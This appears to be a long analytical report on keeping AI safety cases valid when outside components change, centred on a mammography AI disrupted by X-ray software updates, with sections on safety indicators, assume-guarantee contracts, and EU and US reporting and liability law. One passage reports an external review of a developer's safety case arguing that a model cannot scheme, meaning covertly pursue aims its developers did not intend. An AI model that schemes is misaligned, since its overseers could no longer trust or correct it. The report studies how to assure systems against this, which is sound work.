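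A more basic objection is that outputs can change for good reasons. In an example invented by Underwood, customers of an online yarn shop complain about strange recommendations, and revenue falls. The model is working properly, but warm weather has made people want lighter yarn, and the shop's main supplier of it has run out. With a language model, a rise in refusals may be the intended effect of a new safety policy. Gaikwad therefore separates the moment a monitor gives a signal from the moment a person confirms that something is wrong.

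The objection is sound, but waiting for proof of harm would mean waiting for those 2,800 women. It is better to treat a shift as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of a fault. Stopping a system automatically at every alarm can also block correct results, as happened when SilentGuard withheld correct counts along with wrong ones. An investigator can first check the version log for a change on the same date, then run the canary set.

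Updating one machine before the others also helps. In Grampian, the scanners' different upgrade dates helped link the jumps in the recall rate to the new software. The dates were staggered by accident there, but a clinic that controls its own updates could plan this. A deployer of a hosted model can do something similar by sending the same requests to the old and new versions for a few weeks, if the supplier keeps both available.

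## What should a safety case say about components its owner does not control?

An alarm on the flag rate helps only if somebody has already decided what rate is normal, who responds, and how the clinic works in the meantime. Industries that run dangerous plants or vehicles record such decisions in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the practice to British chemical sites in 1989. Developers of driverless cars and advanced AI have since adopted it.

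### The parts of a safety case

The definitions of claim, argument and evidence below follow *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The examples are invented.

| Part | What it is | Example from breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement about the system that is either true or false | The AI system flags at least 85% of the cancers that screening finds at this clinic |
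| Evidence | Facts from tests or records | It flagged 91% of them in stored examinations from the clinic |
| Argument | The reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim | The stored examinations resemble today's, so the system should do about as well today |
| Context | The use and setting to which the claim applies | Routine screening, with two human readers for every woman |
| Assumption | Something the argument needs but the case does not prove | The X-ray machines still process images as they did for the stored examinations |

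A safety case usually covers outside components with assumptions. The developer can test its own model, but it has no evidence of how a manufacturer will process images next year, so it assumes that nothing will change. Whoever approves the case accepts this assumption once. Lee and colleagues explain that a traditional case then stays largely the same until the next design change or certification. A supplier's update is neither, so it doesn't prompt anyone to review the assumption.

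Wagner and Carlan distinguish a valid argument, whose premises would justify its conclusion, from a sound one, whose premises are also true. When a supplier updates the X-ray machines, the argument in the table remains valid but may no longer be sound, and a reader cannot tell from the document. An unwritten assumption is even harder to recheck. In Grampian, the researchers initially knew of no differences between the five machines, so they would have had little reason to write this assumption down.

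### Parts built for an unknown car

Car makers have long bought parts from suppliers who do not know which car the part will go into. The industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, calls such a part a "safety element out of context" and covers the idea in Part 10 (ISO, 2012). According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier states and justifies assumptions in place of the missing information, then derives the part's safety requirements from them.

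Assumptions of use state what the finished car must provide, such as response times and other safety mechanisms. Assumptions of environment cover electrical characteristics, communication protocols and similar conditions. According to Intertek, the supplier also writes a safety manual that tells the car maker how to install, configure and test the part. Under *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip manufacturer Microchip, the company that builds the part into a system is responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption of use.

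The developer of a mammography AI is in much the same position as the chip manufacturer, because it sells one product to clinics with many different machines. It could list the machine models, software versions and processing settings it has tested the product with, and each clinic would have to compare its machines with the list.

The comparison works less well after installation, because a chip stays the same once it is in the car, whereas an X-ray machine's software or a hosted model can change after the buyer has checked every assumption. Wagner and Carlan note that ISO 26262 calls for a plan to maintain the safety case when the system changes, but someone has to know about the change before they can carry out the plan.

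*Safety of Software Intensive Systems from First Principles*, a white paper from the software company Codethink, rejects assessing components separately as "fundamentally inapplicable" to systems with complex software, because nobody can judge software's safety apart from the system around it. This is a strong argument against certifying a language model as safe in general. It is a weaker argument against listing the conditions under which a developer tested its product, since such a list doesn't imply that the product is safe under other conditions.

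### Indicators attached to claims

UL 4600 is a standard for products that operate without human supervision, especially driverless vehicles. It first appeared in April 2020, and the third edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). It covers surroundings that no car company controls. In a presentation on the standard to a mine automation group, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) say a safety case should cover abnormal conditions in infrastructure, including roads, data networks and cloud computing.

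The main tool in ANSI/UL 4600 for checking assumptions in service is the safety performance indicator (SPI). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to revise the safety case.

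Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its remote staff answer cars' requests promptly. It measures the share of requests answered within 30 seconds and sets a threshold of 99%. If the share falls to 70% during a city-wide power cut, the claim is false, even if no car has hit anything. A chart of average waiting times would not count as an SPI, because it has no threshold and is not tied to a claim.

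Some indicators make sense only for a whole fleet. In an example from Koopman and Kane, a company allows for one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident might be the one it allowed for, so the company has to look at the fleet's record before concluding that the claim has failed.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) details the standard's clauses. A company may not rely only on lagging indicators, such as crashes, which count harm that has already happened. It also needs leading indicators, such as the rate of sensor faults, which can give warning before harm occurs. It must deal with the risks of software updates and record which version of a component each measurement came from. Recording versions would be useful for any dependency, because an investigator who finds a jump in the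 figures can then compare the versions.

### A method from York

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out a method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. The method has six stages, from setting the scope to deployment. In one example, an AI system for cancer screening, they observe that performance may vary with the type of X-ray device and its configuration, so "the allowable types and configurations must be defined".

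They published this two years before de Vries and colleagues reported the Grampian upgrade, but it is only an example, included for clarification. The guidance marks its requirements with the word "shall", and one of them comes closer to solving the problem. Developers shall put measures in place to check throughout operation that the key assumptions about the system and its environment still hold, and shall have a way to reduce the risk if those assumptions fail.

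Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with a pedestrian detector that developers have tested only in daylight. The car measures the light and hands control to a human driver if the level falls below a stated limit. This example has almost everything a safety case needs for an outside dependency, including a written assumption, a measurement, a limit and a safe fallback. Light is easy to measure, but a clinic has no equivalent gauge for how an X-ray machine sharpens its images, so it has to use indirect signs such as the version number in the image header.

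AMLAS also covers only the machine-learning component, with a focus on models trained once on labelled data. It requires developers to repeat the deployment stage when they update that component. A manufacturer's update to an X-ray machine would instead come under the duty to monitor assumptions, so developers would miss it if they had not recorded the machine's software as a key assumption. AMLAS refers readers to other guidance for the argument that a system remains safe in operation.

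### Contracts in mathematical form

Engineers who design systems from many parts can write assumptions and promises as an assume-guarantee contract. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions and compares such a contract to a component's datasheet, which lists the conditions a buyer must meet and what the component then delivers.

A behaviour is one complete set of values for everything of interest in the system. A component M is the set of all behaviours it allows. A contract is a pair C = (A, G), where A contains the behaviours in which the assumptions hold and G those in which the guarantees hold. The component fulfils the contract if

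M ∩ A ⊆ G.

The component delivers what its maker guaranteed whenever its surroundings meet the contract's assumptions. If the assumptions fail, it may do anything without breaking the contract.

The contract for the hospital bed whose scale switched from kilograms to pounds might assume that exactly one patient is lying on the bed, and guarantee that the number x it sends is within 1 of the patient's weight w in kilograms (w − 1 ≤ x ≤ w + 1). The AI system's contract assumes the same inequality and guarantees a risk score of a stated accuracy.

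Joining two components is called composition. The formula is simplest if each G also includes every behaviour outside its A, which does not change what the contract requires. *Contract-Based Decomposition* uses this form, in which the joined system has

G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂),

where ¬ means every behaviour not in the set, as *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) sets out. The second part of A drops any assumption that one component guarantees to the other. The hospital therefore no longer has to assume that weights arrive in kilograms, because the bed's manufacturer guarantees it. If the manufacturer guarantees only "a number between 0 and 600", the kilograms remain among the assumptions of the whole system, and the hospital can see the gap before any update happens.

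A further rule, called refinement, covers updates. A new version with contract (A′, G′) may replace the old one if

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.

The new version must work in all the conditions the old one did and guarantee at least as much. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) calls this substitutability. The update to pounds fails because it returns 99 for a 45-kilogram patient, outside the guaranteed range of 44 to 46. If the guarantee were only a number between 0 and 600, the same update would count as non-breaking.

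Another operation, the quotient, works backwards. It takes what the whole system must achieve and the contract of the part a buyer already has, and gives the loosest contract that the missing part must meet. Incer and colleagues built a program, Pacti, that calculates such results when the conditions are linear inequalities, like the one for the bed. In principle, a hospital could use it to work out what to demand from a bed manufacturer.

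For images, even writing the inequality is difficult. Mia's developer would need a guarantee that new software leaves Mia's scores within, say, 0.02 of their old values for the same breast. The X-ray machine's manufacturer cannot promise this because it does not have Mia. The property that matters depends on both the component's output and the AI model that uses it, whether that output is an image, a search ranking or a language model's wording. The owner of the safety case therefore has to measure that property.

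### What writing on advanced AI adds

Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments, point out that applications often depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. The application's owner, unlike an aircraft maker, therefore cannot freeze the configuration it has assured.

One of Lee and colleagues' sample arguments shows how easily a safety case can overlook this. The argument is that a new diagnostic tool is safe because hospitals have used a similar one for two years and "only the interface has changed". In Grampian, the AI system, the machine models and the clinic all stayed the same, so the same reasoning would have supported the upgrade. Lee and colleagues do warn that such analogies need careful justification and weaken as systems diverge. But it is hard to know which differences matter, and finding out usually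 requires a test.

The best-developed proposal for keeping a case current is the dynamic safety case of Cârlan and colleagues (2024). As Lee and colleagues describe it, a management system links each claim to live measurements and helps people to revise the case as the AI system changes. Part of the revision is automatic. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The approach has a close relative in driverless vehicles, where Wagner and Carlan call it a live safety case. It works roughly as follows:

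1. Every claim has links to the test results, designs and records that support it.
2. When one of these records changes, a program finds every claim that depends on it.
3. Indicators from vehicles in service show whether claims still hold.
4. If an indicator crosses its threshold, people investigate and may ground the fleet until they have corrected the vehicle or the argument.

These links lead to records that the owner holds, such as its own test results. When a supplier changes something without announcing it, those records stay the same, so the second step has nothing to act on. Only the indicators in the third step could reveal the change. Someone therefore still has to decide which outside properties a dynamic case should measure.

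Published cases for the most advanced models are less specific. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards. The case also did not state how long it would remain valid. The reviewers recommend that developers justify a period of validity and state what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

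*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a similar gap in developers' published policies. One developer acknowledged that its safety cases need many assumptions but did not spell them out, and scored 50% on that criterion.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a decision by a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working beside people. In conventional safety engineering, RobotCorp could ask its supplier for a component safety case and build its own on top of it. The paper found that developers of frontier models do not currently offer these to customers. Its example safety case for RobotCorp lists things the case relies on but does not assure, including the base model as supplied and the internet.

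Most of this literature is about safety cases owned by the model's developer, and it mainly discusses changes the developer makes. It offers much less to hospitals and banks that need to know how far a hosted model can change before their safety case fails, how quickly they must notice a change, and who has to tell them about it. There is also little evidence from practice. RobotCorp is fictional, and Cârlan and colleagues used a template, so neither shows whether such a case would, in daily use, reveal a supplier's change.

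### A worked entry for an X-ray machine

The established methods already contain most of what an entry for an outside dependency needs. The entry below is an illustration that no clinic or company has adopted. It uses figures from Grampian where they exist, but the alarm levels, the notice period and the yearly review are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component and version | Five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines, software version 1.7, with the processing settings recorded in the image headers |
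| Property relied on | The AI system's scores are spread as they were when the developer set the decision threshold at 0.2712 |
| Tolerated range | No other version or setting. About 13% of women flagged on each machine, with an alarm at 14 or more flags in 50 examinations, or 12 or fewer in 200 |
| Evidence | A test on stored examinations from these machines under version 1.7, with known cancers. No test under any later version |
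| How a change is detected, and how fast | A program compares each image header with this entry and raises an alert at the first mismatch. Flag counts reveal a tripled rate in three or four working days, and a fall to 5% in about three weeks |
| Who must give notice | The manufacturer's service engineer tells the clinic's medical physicist 30 days before any change to image processing. The physicist tells the owner of the safety case and the AI developer |
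| Safe fallback | Two human readers examine the images from that machine, and nobody uses the AI system's result |
| What reopens the case | A new version or setting, an alarm, a replacement machine, or a year since the last review |

The two alarm levels differ because a fall is harder to detect than a rise. In 50 examinations, the clinic expects six or seven flags. If the rate fell to 5%, it would get two or three, which can easily happen by chance even when the rate hasn't changed. In 200 examinations, the expected number falls from 26 to 10. An alarm at 12 or fewer has roughly an 80% chance of going off in the first batch, with about one false alarm in 1,000 batches.

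The version field would have revealed the Grampian upgrade at the first new image, and the flag count would have raised an alarm a few days later. A notice that reached the clinic would have been better than either, since the clinic could have switched to human readers on the day of the upgrade. Recording the version would not always be enough, because machines with the same software version can have different processing settings.

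The evidence field would have exposed the larger problem in Grampian, the unsuitable preset threshold. Mia had not been tested on this machine model, so an honest entry would have been blank, and the clinic would have known to run a local test before using the system.

The fallback field also needs realistic figures. A service like Grampian's would have to screen about 12,000 women to collect enough cancers for a recalibration. If the clinic kept two human readers all along, the fallback requires no extra readings. If the AI system had replaced one of them, the clinic would need about 12,000 extra readings over about eight months, and it might no longer employ the staff to do them.

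For a hosted model, the version field would hold the model's name, which does not reveal changes to the supplier's servers. So the owner would have to rely mainly on a canary set and measurements of the live output.

### Suppliers who will not disclose

One objection is that suppliers do not give the information the entry asks for. Frontier developers do not offer component safety cases, and several hosts gave Chauvin and colleagues no details about suspected changes to the models they hosted.

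In the entry for the X-ray machine, only the notice of changes depends on the manufacturer's cooperation. The clinic can read the version from the image headers, and it or the AI developer can measure everything else. If the manufacturer refuses to give notice, the owner should write "none" in that field so that whoever approves the case can see the refusal. The owner should also tighten the other fields, for example by counting flags more often.

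An owner that cannot justify its original plan can also try to justify a more limited one. In Barrett and colleagues' account, the team playing RobotCorp could not make a convincing case for using the AI agent throughout the company, so it limited the agent to the product-development team and added controls to the process around it. It also sought to justify a smaller decision, which was to pay for better controls and more evidence rather than to deploy the agent. This approach suits a company that can inspect code before it ships, but a hospital that needs a risk score at the bedside within seconds has fewer opportunities to check the output.

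Measurement doesn't fully replace disclosure. A flag count detects an update only after the clinic has started using the new images, and the owner can't write a test for the specific change without a release note.

### Too many dependencies to list

A hospital's computers run a lot of software that other companies maintain. Codethink argues that rigorously analysing everything a modern system runs is possible in theory but not in practice. Filling in eight fields for each component would make the safety case so long that nobody would read it.

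The usual answer is to rank dependencies by the harm they could do. A useful starting point is the method Barrett and colleagues apply to gaps in a decision-maker's understanding. For each gap, the decision-maker records how well they understand the matter and whether the decision depends on it. They can leave the gap alone if the decision does not depend on it. Otherwise, they must close the gap, justify relying on someone else's knowledge, or treat the gap as a reason not to go ahead.

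For the screening clinic, this would leave a short list. A wrong clock on the server does not alter the scores, and a broken network cable produces an error, so each needs a line at most. The machine's image processing needs the full entry because it affects every score, another company can change it, and the output still looks normal after a change. So does the AI developer's own software if the developer can update it remotely.

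A safety case should give more weight to the damage a supplier's change could do than to how often the supplier is likely to make one. In *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program*, Leveson bases warning signs on the assumptions that safety depends on and ranks them by vulnerability instead of likelihood. This suits outside components because the owner rarely has the data to estimate how often a supplier will change something. Long gaps between updates, as in Grampian, could also lead a clinic to conclude that updates are rare.

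Ranking still relies on foresight. Few people would have ranked the drug code behind Boston's missing thyroid reminders near the top. Ratiu and colleagues make the same point about indicators, arguing that a large safety case has too many branches to cover them all. They suggest an additional monitor to detect losses that no lower-level indicator had flagged. Detecting one would show the owner that the ranking had missed something, but only after the harm had occurred.

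Cassano (2015) argues that safety belongs to the system as a whole, so rechecking only the part that changed may miss new hazards elsewhere. Suppose a clinic tolerates up to four extra flags per 100 women from any single cause. An update to the X-ray machines adds three, and an update to the image-compression software adds three more. Each update passes its own check, but together they add six flags. Counting flags at the end of the process catches this combination, which is a good reason to keep at least one indicator on the final output, even when the entries for individual components are good.

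### A document that goes out of date

An entry can be wrong a week after somebody approves it. Wagner and Carlan warn that an argument that no longer matches the system gives a false sense of safety, so an outdated entry may be worse than an acknowledged gap.

Aviation deals with planned changes by making a safety case for the change itself. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2019), sets out how an authority should assess these cases for systems that provide an operational service. A clinic could do something similar on a small scale by writing a page on what the new software alters and testing it on one machine, but only if it hears about the change first.

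Connecting the assumption to a live monitor, as UL 4600 calls for, can catch changes that nobody announces. The header check in the worked entry is the simplest kind of monitor. It runs on every image, so the owner doesn't have to remember to reread the document.

However, Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within its threshold, as when an update makes cancers harder to find without changing the number of flags. They also doubt that leading indicators will always leave enough time to respond before a loss. A yearly review, like the one in the worked entry, gives the owner another chance to find what the monitors missed, although up to a year late.

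The owner may not be able to tell from an alarm how serious the problem is. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, observe that monitoring can show which part of a safety argument has failed without making the change in risk explicit. They propose connecting the measurements to the owner's risk model, and demonstrate this on an aircraft that taxis by itself. The screening clinic would need to estimate how many additional recalls a flag rate of 39% would cause, and how many cancers might be missed if the rate fell to 5%, so that staff know whether to stop the system that morning or investigate during the week.

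Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent without anybody understanding them. A program that automatically rewrites the safety case after every update could keep the document current while the people responsible lose track of what it assumes. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker should have to defend the case without automated help and find the flaw in a plausible but faulty argument. They designed such tests for RobotCorp but have not yet tried them on anyone.

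## What does the law require when an outside component breaks an AI system?

In the worked entry, the clinic received 30 days' notice of a software update, but none of the laws below gives a clinic a general right to such notice. Most require somebody to act only after the update, and usually only once that person knows of a risk or an injury.

Suppose a clinic in an EU country screens 12,000 women a year for breast cancer, with one human reader and one AI system examining each woman's images. In March 2029 the manufacturer of the clinic's X-ray machines updates their software. The AI system then flags 65% of cancers instead of 90%, without reporting an error. This drop is about as large as the difference between Siemens and Philips machines in the Swiss study.

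With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the AI system now misses 18 more a year. If the human reader catches 85% of those, about three more cancers a year go unflagged. At Grampian's rate, about 33 women a year would be diagnosed between screening rounds anyway, so three more would not stand out.

### When the AI Act starts to apply

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These include medical AI products that an outside body must assess before sale, and systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who gets a loan. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of these duties in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028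 for products such as medical devices.

The postponement covers the rules on component suppliers and deployers but not the chapter on monitoring and incident reports, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reports. That date probably has little effect so far, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are also postponed. A developer can therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to report on before December 2027.

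Products already on sale get a longer exemption. The high-risk rules cover a system that reached the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, the date the first unit was sold applies to every later unit of the same type and model. In the example, only the X-ray machine's software has changed, not the AI system's design. If the developer had first sold the system in 2027, no number of updates to the machines would bring it under these rules, but redesigning the model to handle the new images might. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, have a shorter exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030.

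The example therefore assumes that the developer first sold its system after 2 August 2028. The rules for medical AI could change again before then. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying medical-device law (European Parliament, 2025). Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the proposal would make device law the primary framework for such products. Parliament was due to vote on it in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). For now the AI Act's requirements apply directly to medical devices, as Team-NB, which represents the bodies that assess them, points out in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where device law already protects patients equally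 well. It may then limit some of the Act's duties, including the one on supplier agreements, but not those on deployers, monitoring or incident reports.

### Who must give warning of the update

Once the rules apply, the developer of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component used in it. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply with the Act. The text does not mention notice of changes, though a developer could reasonably argue that it cannot comply without such notice. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

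This rule fits a hosted model that the developer pays for. It fits the X-ray machine badly, because the manufacturer sells the machine to the clinic and may have no contract with the AI developer. The agreement covers components "used or integrated in" the AI system, and a machine that sends it images from outside is arguably neither. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes real supply chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the roles the Act defines. Road authorities, website owners and organizations that publish medical guidelines supply nothing to the developer in this sense, so the rule does not cover them.

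The 2026 regulation also made breaches of this rule punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies. These fines apply to "providers and operators". The Act defines operators to include developers, deployers, importers and distributors, but not companies that only supply components. A developer therefore risks a fine if the agreement is missing, but it is unclear whether a supplier could be fined for refusing to sign one.

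Anyone who offers a tool or component to the public under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the agreement requirement, unless the tool or component is a general-purpose AI model. For example, if the mammography system uses a free software library to rescale images and the volunteers who maintain it change a default setting, the Act does not require them to notify the developer. The developer still has its own duties, because the exclusion for open-source AI systems does not cover those sold as high-risk (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

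Article 53 adds a duty for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many assistants. Since 2 August 2025, they have had to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, and keep that information up to date. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The documentation must include how the model interacts with outside hardware and software. The article sets no deadline for announcing a change, and the documentation might still be accurate after a fault in the supplier's servers. Anthropic's three faults in 2025 were of this kind, since the models themselves had not changed. Most open-source models are exempt from this duty too.

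The clearest rule about change notices applies to medical devices. ISO 13485, the quality standard that device makers commonly follow, requires a written agreement, where applicable, that a supplier will tell the buyer before making changes that affect whether a purchased product meets the buyer's requirements. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) incorporated the standard into its rules, which had already required such agreements where possible. But this requirement covers only products the device maker buys. In the example, the AI developer did not buy the clinic's X-ray machine, so nobody has to warn the developer when the machine changes.

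### Who must look for the change

The clinic's duties depend heavily on the developer's instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they use a high-risk system as the instructions describe, and to monitor it on that basis. If the instructions permit only version 1.7 of the X-ray software, the clinic needs some way to notice version 1.8 and must stop using the AI system on images from the new version. If the instructions mention only the X-ray machine's model, the clinic can miss the update without clearly breaking this rule.

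The clinic must also ensure that the input data suits the system's purpose, but only as far as it controls that data. The clinic chooses which images to send, while the manufacturer determines how the machine processes them. A court would have to decide how far the clinic's control extends.

The developer has a broader duty to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime (activeMind.legal, *Article 72*). The data may come from deployers or other sources. The monitoring must include interactions with other AI systems where relevant, and the European Commission's *Recital 155* extends this to "other devices and software", which would probably include an X-ray machine. But a recital helps to interpret a law and creates no duty of its own. Article 72 does not specify what to measure or how quickly a developer must notice a change.

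Each developer will largely decide those details. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, but the Commission now has to publish only guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. A developer could comply by reviewing the clinic's results once a year, or it could count flags every day and see the fall within weeks.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for breast screening. If a woman screened in April 2029 finds a lump in June 2030, a clinic that kept its logs for the minimum period would have deleted the record of her score months earlier. An investigator would have to run the old images through the AI system again, which works only if both the images and the version of the system used in April 2029 still exist.

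### What happens once somebody suspects a fault

Suppose instead that a radiographer at the clinic notices in April 2029 that the AI system is flagging far fewer women. If the clinic has reason to believe that normal use may endanger patients, it must stop using the system and notify the authority and the developer or distributor "without undue delay". Once the developer knows of such a risk, Article 20 requires it to investigate the causes immediately and inform the authorities.

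These are the Act's best provisions for silent failures because they apply before anyone is hurt. But they still depend on someone seeing a low flag rate as a danger, and a manager who mistook it for an improvement would have no reason to report it.

The warning may also fail to reach everyone who needs it. The clinic tells its AI developer, and the developer tells the authorities and the other users of its product. Neither has to tell other companies whose AI systems read images from the same X-ray machines, even though the update may have affected those systems too.

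Banks face a similar situation when a data vendor redefines a column that a credit-scoring system uses. The AI Act treats a bank's monitoring duty as fulfilled if the bank complies with financial law on internal governance. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, a bank's contract for a technology service that supports a critical function must require the supplier to report developments that might materially affect its ability to provide the service. The vendor might not have to report a redefined column, because it still delivers the data on time.

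### When a serious incident must be reported

A serious incident triggers the Act's reporting deadlines. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an AI system gives wrong results for a year but causes none of these harms, it has not had a serious incident.

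The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the developer to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a link between the AI system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the developer, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the developer, it must follow the reporting rules itself.

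For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so a missed cancer falls under medical-device law alone unless it also involves such a breach. If the X-ray update had made the AI system worse mainly for one ethnic group, the developer might have to report discrimination under the AI Act and injuries under device law.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, defines a serious incident more broadly. The definition includes a malfunction or a decline in a device's performance that led, might have led or might lead to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. The 15 extra cancers a year that the human reader catches could count, because without that reader the women might have gone untreated. The manufacturer has 15 days to report after it learns of the incident, 10 if there was a death or an unexpected serious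 deterioration, and two if there is a serious threat to public health. If it is unsure whether it must report, it has to report anyway. The regulation leaves hospitals' duty to report largely to national law.

The two devices in the example have different manufacturers. The X-ray manufacturer can point out that its images look fine to radiologists, as they did in Grampian, and the AI developer can point out that its system still gives the same score to the same image. Each could conclude in good faith that its own device has not malfunctioned. The developer's position is weaker, because its device now finds fewer cancers in normal use and the definition covers a decline in performance.

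A failure in the other direction, as in Grampian, would mostly cause needless recalls. Device manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. This rule suits gradual or widespread failures, but manufacturers can apply it only if clinics send them their figures.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the AI Act's incident reports as a way to "create an early warning system" for authorities. A report can give early warning of a fault that could harm people elsewhere, but it would come late for the woman who finds a lump in June 2030. The 15-day reporting period would start about 15 months after the update, and only if someone connected her missed cancer with the AI system. The Commission's accompanying notice, *AI Act* (2025), asked for examples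 of how these reports interact with other reporting rules.

Investigators can also lose evidence held by a component's supplier. Under Article 73, a developer may not alter its AI system after an incident in a way that could affect the search for the cause until it has told the authorities. The article places no such restriction on the supplier. A model host could repair its servers soon after the incident, and nobody could then reproduce the fault.

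### Security law and silent failures

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has much shorter deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

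Neither trigger fits an ordinary update that changes how an image looks or how a tool interprets a filter. The Act also excludes medical devices and most road vehicles, which have their own rules. It would cover a case where attackers broke into a software company and added malicious code to an update, because this counts as severe even if the software continues to work normally. An update like the one to postmark-mcp would be harder to deal with, because the package's own publisher added the code that stole the emails.

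The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers that find a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source one, to report it to whoever maintains the component. The AI Act has no equivalent reporting requirement for a component that makes results less accurate.

### Who is liable for the harm

Liability law offers the injured woman compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for death, injury and some other losses that a defective product causes, whether or not they were careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product.

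Two provisions are relevant when an outside component changes. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A mammography system needs an X-ray machine, and manufacturers are known to update these machines, so the system's developer could be liable for failing to prepare for an update. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by showing that its product was safe when sold if a later software update under its control caused the defect. This rule could apply to the X-ray manufacturer, but the woman would first have to show that the updated machine was defective, even though its images still worked well for human readers.

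A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. For example, a model host could argue that the developer had set an unsuitable decision threshold. Volunteers who supply open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds the software into its product is not.

The woman must normally prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and she has shown that it is likely. She has three years to claim from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to claim normally expires after ten years, or after 25 for injuries that emerge slowly. These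 rules don't require anyone to tell her that an update took place. The risk of paying damages may encourage a company to monitor its suppliers, but patients won't bring claims over a failure they don't recognise.

### The same update in the United States

In the United States, the AI developer would have to report to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. A malfunction includes any failure to perform as intended, so a developer that learned of the fall from 90% to 65% would probably have to report it even if the human readers had caught every cancer so far. The deadline would be five working days if urgent action were needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

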